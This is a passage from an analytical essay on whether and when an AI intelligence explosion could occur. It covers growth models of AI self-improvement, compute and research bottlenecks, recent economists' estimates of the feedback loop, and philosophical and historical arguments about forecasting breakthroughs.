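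This clause could make the argument impossible to refute if people could blame any failure on a defeater, but Chalmers's definition is narrow enough to avoid this. If governments ban the research, the ability to continue still exists, so the argument stands. If researchers and machines try their best and the gains dwindle anyway, there is no defeater, and the proportionality thesis is false.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the premises must accept that AI++ will be created unless something prevents it. But the conclusion's only timescales are the centuries and decades that Chalmers stipulated.

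### What happens when the steps are uncertain

Few people are certain of every premise. Nielsen showed how to combine their doubts by assigning a probability to each of Vinge's steps:

P(C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given B)

A person can think each step of the argument is at least as likely as not and still find the conclusion improbable. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance to human-level machines within the century, a 50% chance that such machines would rapidly improve themselves, and a 50% chance that this would transform the world beyond recognition. The chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15, or 15%.

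Nielsen did not defend particular values, but he thought justifying very high or low ones would require more knowledge of the brain and of computers than anybody had. He allowed P(A) and P(B given A) to range from 0.1 to 0.9, and P(C given B) from 0.2 to 0.9. The product then lies between 0.2% and about 73%, or between roughly 1% and 50% with the narrower ranges he considered moderate. He concluded that a reasonable person should take the singularity seriously unless they have a deep argument against it.

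The ranges are wide enough to include most opinions, but the formula helps show where people disagree. Progress in AI can settle step A without settling whether self-improvement would be fast. If human-level machines came to seem certain, P(A) would be 1, but Nielsen's moderate ranges for the other two steps would still allow an overall probability anywhere from 6% to 64%.

The formula is also correct only if C cannot happen without B. This is true of Vinge's scenario, but machines of human ability might transform the world because companies could run millions of copies. If the person in the example gives C a 20% chance when A happens without B, this adds 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.06, and the total probability of C rises to 21%.

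### When a feedback loop speeds up

Whether step B follows from step A depends on the returns to research, meaning how much further progress a given gain in research ability yields. Let A now stand for the ability of AI systems to do AI research. A simple model makes its growth depend on its current level:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here k sets the initial speed, and the exponent r measures the returns. The percentage growth rate is kA^(r−1). As ability rises, this rate falls if r is below 1, stays constant if r is 1, and increases if r is above 1.

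Each doubling of ability counts as one generation. The first is assumed to take two years, and each later generation takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before it.

| Returns (r) | Years taken by each of the first five doublings | Years for five | Years for ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2, 2.8, 4, 5.7, 8 | 22.5 | 150 |
| 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.4, 1, 0.7, 0.5 | 5.6 | 6.6 |

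If r is 1.5, the formula goes to infinity after 6.8 years. Yudkowsky's example, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, corresponds to r = 2. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is 0.5, each generation takes longer than the last, but ability still grows without limit, so AI++ would arrive eventually. Diminishing returns of this kind would therefore refute Chalmers's claim that AI++ will come "soon after", but not his claim that it will come.

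All three rows are consistent with Good's premises, because in each row every machine is better than its predecessor. The first doubling takes the same time in all three, so someone who observed only that doubling could not tell which row described the real process.

Growth can also be faster than exponential and never reach infinity. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, replaces A^r with a general function f(A). The time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

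t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

If this integral is finite, ability A becomes infinite in a finite time. For f(A) = A log A the integral is infinite, and ability grows as an exponential of an exponential. It doubles more and more often, rather than at regular intervals as it would at a fixed percentage rate, but it remains finite on every date. Ord thinks such growth could occur if each researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers rose.

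He also points out that these equations leave out the time needed to build each new system. Suppose that every generation takes six months, and that ability first doubles, then quadruples, then rises sixteenfold. Ability quickly becomes enormous but stays finite on every date. If each generation instead adds only one unit of ability but takes half as long as the last, starting from six months, then infinitely many generations would fit into a finite time, as in Yudkowsky's example. In this case, that time is one year.

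A blow-up therefore requires the time per generation to approach zero. Designers may be able to shorten the training of a new model, but presumably not without limit. Ord expects any faster-than-exponential progress to end when the time per generation can shrink no further, although it may have produced very large gains by then.

### How knowledge becomes computing power

Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil discussed a version of this problem in the late 1990s. They agreed that faster computers would help people and machines gain knowledge, and that more knowledge would lead to faster computers. But they could get quite different growth curves depending on how much computing power a unit of knowledge yields.

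Let W be knowledge about building computers and V the speed of computers. Assume that knowledge accumulates in proportion to the computing done, so dW/dt = V in suitable units.

Kurzweil assumed that speed is proportional to knowledge, or V = W. Then dW/dt = W, and both grow exponentially. He added that society spends exponentially more on computing, which turned the result into an exponential of an exponential, the faster-than-exponential growth behind his forecasts.

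Moravec, in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), assumed that each unit of knowledge W multiplies speed V by a fixed factor, so V = e^W. Then dW/dt = e^W, which gives V = 1/(T − t), and speed goes to infinity at time T. In the earlier model, Kurzweil's assumption without the extra spending corresponds to r = 1, and Moravec's to r = 2.

One could also assume that knowledge becomes less useful as it accumulates, for example that V = √W. Computing speed then rises by the same amount each year, and r is 0. All three assumptions include the feedback loop between machines and knowledge, but one yields linear growth, one exponential growth and one a singularity.

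Some evidence supported Moravec. An invention that makes chips 10% faster usually does so whatever their original speed, and Kurzweil himself regarded V = W as conservative for this reason. If human researchers add knowledge at a constant rate, V = e^W also gives regular exponential growth, as in Moore's law.

But the number of researchers grew. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If each researcher had stayed as productive, chips should have improved much faster than they did.

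### The objection that ideas get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad uses evidence of this kind in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) to argue that sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim that its defenders have not supported. Good ideas usually become harder to find, as they did in the chip industry. Growth also tends to run into bottlenecks, and physical limits eventually stop any process that uses matter and energy. He also notes that exponential increases in computing power have often produced only roughly linear gains at tasks such as playing chess.

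He also rejects Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had pointed out that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a very large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed the computer and the average person designed nothing important. The comparison suggests that small advantages can matter a great deal, but it does not establish that later advantages will matter as much once the easier discoveries are gone.

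Thorstad is right that the deductive argument needs evidence here, and that Good and Chalmers offered little. But his example of computer chips is weaker evidence against the argument than it seems. Chip density doubled about twenty times over the roughly four decades that Bloom and colleagues studied, while the number of researchers needed for each doubling doubled only about four times. If each doubling of chip density had also doubled the number of researchers, because the chips could do the research, the number of researchers would have grown much faster than the number needed, and progress would have accelerated.

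A standard equation from growth economics captures this contest. In the form that Ord gives, research labour L improves a technology A as follows:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

δ is the productivity of each researcher. λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's effort. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the researchers are AI programs and A is their efficiency, the same hardware can run twice as many of them whenever A doubles. L is then proportional to A, and the exponent r becomes 1 + λ − β. The loop speeds up if λ is greater than β.

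If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers produce 1.41 times as much progress. With β at 0.4, each doubling of efficiency makes the next one 1.32 times as hard, and progress gradually speeds up. With β at 0.6, the next doubling is 1.52 times as hard, and progress slows down. Thorstad's observation that ideas get harder to find is true in both cases, so telling them apart requires measuring how quickly ideas get harder to find.

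For chips, the figures from Bloom and colleagues imply a λ/β of about five, far above the required level of one. This doesn't mean a hardware explosion was ever near, since chips could not do the work of chip designers. The ratio may also not hold for AI software, where researchers depend on expensive experiments and the record is much shorter.

### Limits from computing and experiments

An AI that does research needs computers to run experiments as well as to think, because testing a new training method usually means training models with it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models. If a laboratory had a thousand times as many researchers but no additional computers, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

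In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily AI companies can replace computing with researchers, using changes in spending on each as prices and wages moved. In one version of their model, the two were good substitutes. In another, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, they were strong complements, so extra researchers would be of little use without extra computing. The data did not show which version is right.

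Part of the difficulty is that companies have expanded research labour and computing together. Nobody has yet observed what happens when research labour grows a thousandfold while computing stays the same, but a software explosion would have to continue under those conditions.

Better software may also need larger training runs before it helps. Gundlach and colleagues argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that algorithms have improved much more at large scale than at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues report that the estimated gain from better algorithms is about 2.5-fold a year for frontier models and 1.5-fold for small ones.

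Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of this limit. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and T the amount of computing used for training. Capability is then T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing unless T also increases.

Machines could in turn help to produce more computers. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves its own software, improves the design of chips, and expands chip production. If the two hardware loops were running, a shortage of chips would delay an explosion but not rule it out. But factories and power stations take years to build, so the hardware loops are probably much slower than the software loop.

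The gains may also fade because AI can improve only some parts of the work. Suppose that training consists of two processes that each use half the computing. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total computing needed falls to 55% of what it was. Even if that process needed no computing at all, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, a period of acceleration that ends when the part AI has not improved accounts for most of the computing.

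Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot may clear the low branches quickly, giving the orchard's owner a large one-off benefit, but somebody still has to reach the high branches. A better robot could reach higher, so under the model, one would have to measure whether each improvement in reach brings enough new apples.

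### Attempts to measure the loop

Since 2025, several researchers have tried to estimate the returns to AI software research. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 doublings of software efficiency for each doubling of research effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They thought full automation would probably compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, but probably not more than ten years. Their range extends well below and above 1, the level at which the loop can sustain its own acceleration.

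People also draw opposite conclusions from how laboratories already use AI. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that held a workshop on the subject in July 2025, some observers think fully automated AI research is on the way, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools.

In September 2026, Cunningham and eight other economists published the most explicit test so far. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing stopped growing. In their model, it would if the product of three quantities exceeds 1: how much efficiency responds to research effort, how much research effort responds to AI capability, and how much capability responds to efficiency.

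Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, which suggests that a 1% increase in effort raises efficiency by about 1%. A 1% gain in efficiency in turn raises a model's score by about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests. There was almost no direct evidence on how much a more capable model adds to research effort, but these estimates imply that each point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15% for an intelligence explosion to occur.

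Suppose a laboratory raises its algorithmic efficiency by 10%, and its models gain about 0.6 points as a result. If each point adds 15% to research productivity, the improved models eventually generate almost another 10% of efficiency, and the loop sustains itself. If each point adds only 9%, the next round yields about 5.5% and the one after that about 3%, so the gains fade.

They estimated the real figure at about 9% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the company released the earlier model in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, whereas reaching the threshold would have required roughly a ninefold gain.

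Cunningham and colleagues therefore judge that the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but they think it is getting stronger, because recent improvements in AI have helped researchers far more than early ones did. An average over sixteen points could easily understate the value for the latest models.

The result is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues mention Anson Ho's higher estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would drop to about 7.5% per point, below the 9% they calculated. But that 9% is probably too high, because it is based on engineers' opinions of their own productivity. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a survey of technical workers, would give about 4.4% per point, which is below even the lower threshold. Research effort may also now be growing faster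 than threefold, which would raise the threshold.

Two of the nine economists stressed these limits in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. They called the calibration very loose and said it was a first draft. They did not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A feedback loop below the threshold can still speed up progress. At 9% per point, the three quantities multiply to a little under 0.6. In the same model, feedback of this strength would eventually make progress slightly more than twice as fast as it would be from growth in human research and computing alone, but only as long as those outside inputs kept growing.

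Acceleration in AI research might also leave much of the world unchanged at first. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the economy. A machine can check quickly whether an algorithm runs faster, but judging a business plan or a medical treatment may take years. Chalmers had a similar concern in 2010, and his general argument requires the other abilities people care about to increase along with the self-amplifying ability.

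### The warning of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* through a University of Cambridge programme on AI science and policy (정, 2026, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협*). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The researchers think preliminary evidence suggests that a software-driven explosion is possible, according to HotNews.ro (*„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*).

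The 22 researchers add copying to Good's loop. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a few thousand people now develop the most advanced models, and full automation could add the equivalent of millions more. The researchers acknowledge that hardware limits, the difficulty of automating everything and diminishing returns could slow or prevent the explosion.

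According to 정, they expect AI to automate, within about two years, most research projects that now take people months. InfoCom attributes similar estimates for full automation to trends in test results and other evidence. The timing is therefore an inductive forecast rather than a deduction from the loop, and it carries the usual risk that the trend will change.

This conclusion is easier to reconcile with Cunningham and colleagues' result than it appears, because the two groups use "intelligence explosion" differently. Cunningham and colleagues mean that capabilities go to infinity in finite time, whereas Hinton and his co-authors mean something much weaker, that AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

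Even the slow case in the earlier table can meet it. Suppose that r is 0.5, but automation suddenly provides a thousand times as many researchers, which makes progress thirty times as fast. Five doublings would then take nine months instead of 22.5 years. At a steady two years per doubling, they would have taken ten years, so a decade of progress would fit into nine months even though each doubling took longer than the last. This assumes that the extra researchers could speed up progress thirtyfold with the computers available. If experiments are the bottleneck, the gain could be far smaller.

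## The view that decisive breakthroughs cannot be foreseen

An intelligence explosion can begin only once machines can do most of AI research, and getting there may require an idea that nobody has had yet. Some people argue that if it does, we can't predict when the transition will come from either a growth curve or a deduction. The philosopher Karl Popper and his followers think that predicting a new idea is impossible in principle. Yudkowsky argues from history that in practice experts fail to see breakthroughs coming, sometimes even their own.

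### Popper's argument

Popper gave his argument in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book against theories, such as Marxism, that claim to find laws of history and foretell its next stages. *Can we predict the future course of history?* lists its five steps, which are roughly these:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
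3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So no scientific theory of historical development can support such predictions.
5. So people who look for laws of history in order to predict it are pursuing a mistaken aim.

The argument depends on step 2, which Popper found convincing in itself. If knowledge grows, he wrote, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who understood in 1957 how the internet would work would already have had the idea, so it would not have been a future discovery.

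Popper admitted that this was not a proof, but he had developed one, which he published in *The Open Universe* in 1982. He concluded that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Roughly, if a computer needs a year to reach a result, it could predict that result today only by finishing the year's reasoning today, and then the result would not lie in the future. A teacher can predict what a pupil will know by the summer because the teacher already knows it, but nobody already knows what humanity as a whole will learn.

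Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that step 2 is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people don't know yet, then nobody knows it yet, but it doesn't follow that any such knowledge exists. Similarly, a professor can't show that students will get some exam questions wrong by pointing out that they don't know the answers they don't know. The article still argues that we should expect future discoveries to surprise us, because so many past ones did. That is a good reason, but it is inductive and doesn't show that foreseeing discoveries is logically impossible.

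Popper also allowed some social predictions. For example, economists can test a theory by predicting what will happen under certain conditions. He ruled out only predictions of history that the growth of knowledge might upset. Few events could depend more on the growth of knowledge than the transition, so his argument applies to forecasts of it.

### Knowing the idea and knowing when it will come

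In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated Popper's argument with a story. Two people in the Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes the rim, spokes and hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it.

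We can predict a future idea without having it if the prediction is general enough. For example, someone could predict that "somebody will find an easier way to move heavy loads" without knowing what that way is. Similarly, according to Mises Wire, people at the beginning of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to make a television set. Popper and MacIntyre show that we can't know the content of an idea before anyone has it, but this doesn't rule out describing what the idea will do or estimating when somebody will have it.

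But a forecaster who is free to make an estimate may not have a good one. According to Pickens's *Why Did It Take So Long To Invent the Wheel?*, the wheel and axle appeared only around 3500 BC, when people were already casting metal alloys and building canals and sailboats. The hard part was connecting a stable platform to a rolling cylinder. The Stone Age forecaster's vaguer prediction would have come true eventually, but he could not have known that it would take thousands of years.

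The physicist David Deutsch goes further than MacIntyre. In *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with Joe Walker, he distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. His example is someone in 1900 trying to forecast energy production. Scientists had only recently discovered radioactivity and did not know that it could provide power. Even a forecaster who learned by magic that nuclear power was coming might have concluded that carbon dioxide would therefore not build up in the atmosphere. To avoid that mistake, the forecaster would also have had to foresee an environmental movement that opposed nuclear power.

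Deutsch doesn't think probabilities solve the problem. Zender quotes a passage in which he denies that any good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" when new knowledge will significantly affect it. He told Walker that astronomers can calculate the chance that an asteroid from the asteroid belt will hit us, because they can explain how those asteroids move. But he rejected Toby Ord's estimate, in *The Precipice*, of a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He would presumably reject a hazard rate for the transition as well.

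The view that decisive breakthroughs cannot be foreseen seems too strong. A patent office can forecast how many applications it will receive next year without knowing what they will contain, because next year will probably resemble recent years. Finding a suitable reference class for the transition to a singularity may be hard, but that is a practical difficulty.

Deutsch finds it hard to do without dates. Walker asked him about a passage in one of his books saying that people will achieve immortality within the next few lifetimes. Deutsch replied that if he had written that people would solve the problem within a given number of years, it was a prophecy and he was wrong to write it. He could still defend the claim that no known law of nature requires people to die of ageing. Like Chalmers's argument, this supports a conclusion about what is possible but gives no date. Yet in the same interview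 he praised a book from around 1970 about whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984. He said it explained why the system could not last and that its date was only five years out. His own rule should have excluded that forecast too, because the fate of a state depends heavily on what its people learn and come to believe.

The history of nuclear energy suggests that foresight can improve in stages. In 1900, nobody could have described a nuclear reactor. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs into a 1914 novel without knowing how to make one. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and around the end of 1938 scientists discovered that uranium atoms can split. Within months, teams in Paris and New York had found that each split releases extra neutrons, which could split more atoms. Physicists could then start taking measurements to find out whether a reactor would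 work, and the first one ran in December 1942.

Popper's argument applies fully to a forecaster in 1900, but only weakly to a physicist in 1940 who knew the mechanism and was trying to estimate how long the engineering would take. Good's 1965 paper described the transition, so people who have forecast it since then are better off than the forecaster of 1900. Whether they are more like Wells or the physicist of 1940 depends on whether a decisive idea is still missing.

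### Simultaneous invention

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 cases in which several people independently made the same discovery at about the same time. Such cases would be rare if discoveries depended only on flashes of individual genius. According to Kelly (2010), Ogburn and Thomas searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for the years 1420 to 1901. Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts* notes that in most of their cases the inventors worked within the same decade.

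Five men had claims to the steamboat, and at least six said they had independently applied electricity to the railway. Kelly mentions three cases in chemistry, including the liquefaction of oxygen, in which different people made the same discovery within about a month of each other. In 1876 Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent a few hours before his rival Elisha Gray reached the patent office, as (Roughly) Daily (2025) recounts.

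The usual explanation for multiple discoveries, as the sociologist Robert Merton described it in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), is that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough people are working on the problem. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once the railway and the electric motor existed.

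In a simple model, n teams start work when the last prerequisite becomes available, each with the same hazard rate h. On average, the first success takes 1/(nh) years, and the second follows 1/((n − 1)h) years later. With ten teams and a hazard rate of 5% a year each, those times are 2 and 2.2 years. So with several teams, the gap between the first two successes is about as long as the wait for the first. Gaps of less than a decade therefore suggest that people often found these ideas within a decade or so of their becoming possible.

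This estimate is probably too optimistic, because a second inventor usually counts as independent only if they haven't heard of the first. If Gray had been twenty years behind Bell, he would already have known about the telephone, and nobody would have listed him as an independent inventor. Lists of independent discoveries therefore tend to leave out cases with long gaps. Clancy argues more generally in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists prove that independent discovery is possible but not that it is common, since nobody compiled them from a full survey of ideas.

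Some inventions also appear long after they become possible. The historian Joan Bromberg found that the ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, had been available for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining them. The writer Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily, suspects that such delays are common. The wheel may be an extreme example. Archaeologists cited by Pickens think it was probably invented only once, which would be surprising if its invention had been inevitable.

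It can also be hard to tell whether the list of prerequisites is complete. Several of the people credited with inventing the electric railway ran small vehicles or models in the 1830s and 1840s, but commercial lines became viable only in about 1880, when dynamos supplied electricity far more cheaply than batteries. A forecaster in 1840 who foresaw that electric motors would drive trains but overlooked the cost of power could have been wrong about the date by decades.

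Simultaneous invention counts against the view that breakthroughs come at random. It also suggests that progress toward the transition doesn't depend on one genius or one company. A discovery is very unlikely before its prerequisites exist and much likelier afterwards, especially if many teams are looking for it. This may give a forecaster a rough earliest date and a reason to raise the hazard rate after it, but only if the forecaster knows what the prerequisites are. Ogburn and Thomas thought that inventions were inevitable once their preconditions were in place, but still unknowable in advance.

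### Why Yudkowsky expects no fire alarm

Yudkowsky made the practical case in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. The essay begins with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire while the room slowly filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students reacted 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored the smoke.

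People in a group try to look calm while they check how the others are reacting, so everyone sees calm faces and stays put. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears the alarm and knows that the others have heard it too, so they can all leave without looking foolish.

Yudkowsky thinks that AI will show many signs of progress but give no clear warning, because people will always be able to argue about what an achievement means. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that a program able to beat anyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 without having any such general intelligence. People learned something about the progress of AI, but they also learned that chess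 required less general intelligence than many had thought. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo's later victory at the board game Go more seriously, because its methods were more general. But there are no other cases from which to learn how long AGI usually takes to arrive after a computer wins at Go.

He doesn't expect experts to be a good substitute for an alarm either. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he led the team that produced the first one. Most other people knew less than Wright or Fermi. A breakthrough depends on what the best-informed team knows, so a physicist outside Fermi's project could still have thought nuclear energy was decades away while the reactor was running in Chicago.

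Researchers also tend to judge the future by how difficult their present work feels. Yudkowsky estimated that one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field of neural networks could barely manage about five years earlier. But researchers' own work never starts to feel easy, because companies pay them to work on whatever is still difficult. How difficult the work feels is therefore a poor guide to how much remains to be done.

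His most damaging charge is that many experts who call AGI distant have no model of progress at all. At a conference, after several well-known researchers had agreed that it was far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing that AI would certainly not do within two years. After a silence, one panellist suggested that AI would not reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can use common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then 50 to 60%. The prediction seems to have held for the two years, but several systems passed 90% in 2019.

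He also cites a survey by Grace and colleagues of researchers who had presented at two AI conferences in 2015. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines doing every occupation within 121 years. A random subset, asked instead about machines doing every task, gave a 50% chance within 44 years, although the two events are nearly the same. The group asked about occupations had first estimated dates for several particular jobs, which may have led them to give a later date for all occupations. Either way, forecasts that differ by 77 years depending on how the question is asked can't rest on much knowledge of the date.

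Yudkowsky (2021) argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that people can predict some things about a technology, but rarely when it will arrive. His examples are nuclear weapons and flight, which people foresaw without predicting that they would arrive in 1945 and 1903. He thinks almost nobody gets the timing right until about two years beforehand, and often not even then.

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay has held up less well in its prediction that people would be afraid of looking foolish if they said AGI was near, at least until very late. By September 2026, Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors were publicly discussing the automation of months-long research projects within about two years. Either it is already very late, or people needed less of an alarm than he thought. But he was right that no single event would settle the argument, since well-informed people still disagree about what the evidence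 shows.

### How good are the historical examples?

Ord's *The Precipice* and Yudkowsky's essay both use the cases of Rutherford, Fermi and Wright. Michael Aird examined these cases in *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020). He largely agreed with Ord's and Yudkowsky's conclusions but thought the cases were weaker evidence than they appeared.

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading expert on the atom, dismissed the idea of harnessing atomic energy as "moonshine". Ord writes that Szilard thought of the chain reaction the next morning. Rutherford's confidence had annoyed Szilard and made him look for a way to harness that energy, so Aird found the failed prediction less surprising than if the timing had been a coincidence. The exact date of Szilard's idea is disputed, and Rutherford may have been trying to hide the possibility of a weapon. A commenter on Aird's post replied that the link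 between the remark and the discovery makes breakthroughs even harder to forecast, since Rutherford could hardly have expected his remark to help prove him wrong.

According to Ord, Fermi called the chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when asked, said he meant 10%. Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Aird points out that events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so Fermi may not have made a mistake. Yudkowsky's version, in which Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction was impossible, gives the same number. Another of Aird's commenters argued that the exact figure hardly matters, because less than four years before the reactor ran, one of the best physicists in the world lacked most of the information he needed to know that it could.

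The evidence for Wright's forecast is a speech he gave in 1908, seven years after the remark. He may have misremembered or embellished it, or he may have just been venting his frustration in 1901. Even if he meant it literally, he said it once, in private, and never presented it publicly as a forecast.

Suppose he did mean it, and that fifty years was a reasonable estimate of the average wait given what he knew. With a constant hazard rate of 2% a year, the chance of success within two years is about 4%. So if a hundred inventors all reasonably expect to wait fifty years, about four of them should succeed within two. People will cite those four as examples of expert blindness and overlook the other ninety-six. Under a constant hazard rate, the chance of success doesn't rise as time passes, so even an honest forecaster couldn't tell an imminent breakthrough from a distant one. This is close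 to Yudkowsky's own description, but it doesn't imply that anyone forecast badly.

Yudkowsky also mentions that most of the world first learned of atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. Aird thinks wartime secrecy explains much of this. The US government didn't even tell Harry Truman about the bomb while he was vice-president. When a government hides a project from people, their surprise is weak evidence of whether those working on it could have predicted its success.

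Aird's most important objection concerns how Ord and Yudkowsky chose their examples. People who look for famous mistakes will probably find four whether experts are right 99% of the time or 1% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then close to one, so the examples barely help to distinguish the two possibilities. If somebody had instead picked four expert forecasts at random and all four had been wrong, the likelihood ratio would be nearly a hundred million to one in favour of experts being right only 1% of the time. Aird did not know how Ord and Yudkowsky had chosen their examples, but he guessed that it was not at random.

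The cases still show that confident experts can be wrong about such things, and Aird accepts this. But estimating how often experts are wrong would require a collection of forecasts that nobody had selected for their results.

### Paul Allen and Ray Kurzweil

In October 2011, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed Kurzweil's date of 2045, arguing that breakthroughs are unpredictable. In their *MIT Technology Review* article *The Singularity Isn't Near*, they wrote that a singularity would require much better software as well as faster computers, and that people would need a scientific understanding of human thought before they could write this software. They said such understanding comes from irregular breakthroughs, which don't follow the price of computing. They also described a "complexity brake", meaning that the more scientists learn about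 a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need to make further progress.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that month, in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*, by comparing technological progress to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of a single molecule, but the laws of thermodynamics accurately describe the gas as a whole. He argued that, similarly, nobody can predict which project will succeed, but the overall price and performance of computing follow a regular path.

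To show that software improves too, Kurzweil cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and about one minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a speedup of roughly 1,000 times and better algorithms for roughly 43,000 times. He also thought Allen exaggerated the brain's complexity. The human genome, which contains the brain's design, would fit into about 50 million bytes after compression, so much of the brain's detail must come from repeating the same patterns.

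The gas analogy works when progress is the sum of many small advances. If a technology typically gains from 100 independent improvements in a decade, the number will usually vary by about 10%, so total progress will be fairly predictable. If everything depends on a single idea, there is nothing to average. Knowing the pressure of a gas doesn't help predict when one particular molecule will escape through a hole. Kurzweil's planning example has a similar weakness, because people already knew how to solve planning problems slowly, whereas in 2011 nobody knew how to write a program with human-level intelligence at any speed.

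Allen and Greaves were therefore right that hardware trends cannot be used to predict when a missing idea will be found. But they also claimed that the missing idea was a complete science of human thought, and that now looks wrong. The AI systems that engineers now use to write software and help with research came from training large neural networks on huge amounts of data, without such a science. To claim that a breakthrough is indispensable is itself to make a prediction about future knowledge, so anyone who thinks such knowledge cannot be foreseen should be cautious about making that claim.

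Allen and Greaves ended with a forecast that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near. This doesn't follow from their argument. If nobody can foresee when the necessary breakthroughs will come, nobody can know that they won't come within ninety years. They could defend such a long wait only with evidence that these breakthroughs are rare or that a great many are still needed. The complexity brake was meant to provide that evidence, but it doesn't establish how long the wait should be.

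### Preparing without a date

Some people argue that because nobody knows how to build such a machine, it must be far away and there is no need to prepare. Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty, and argues that preparation should start now because nobody knows how far away the machine is. He borrows Stuart Russell's example that if astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today.

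If we don't know how to do something, the breakthrough could still be two years away or two hundred, so we can't infer that it is far off. Our ignorance may be good evidence against a breakthrough next month, especially if the best-informed researchers don't know how to do it either, but it can't justify confidence that none will come in the next thirty years.

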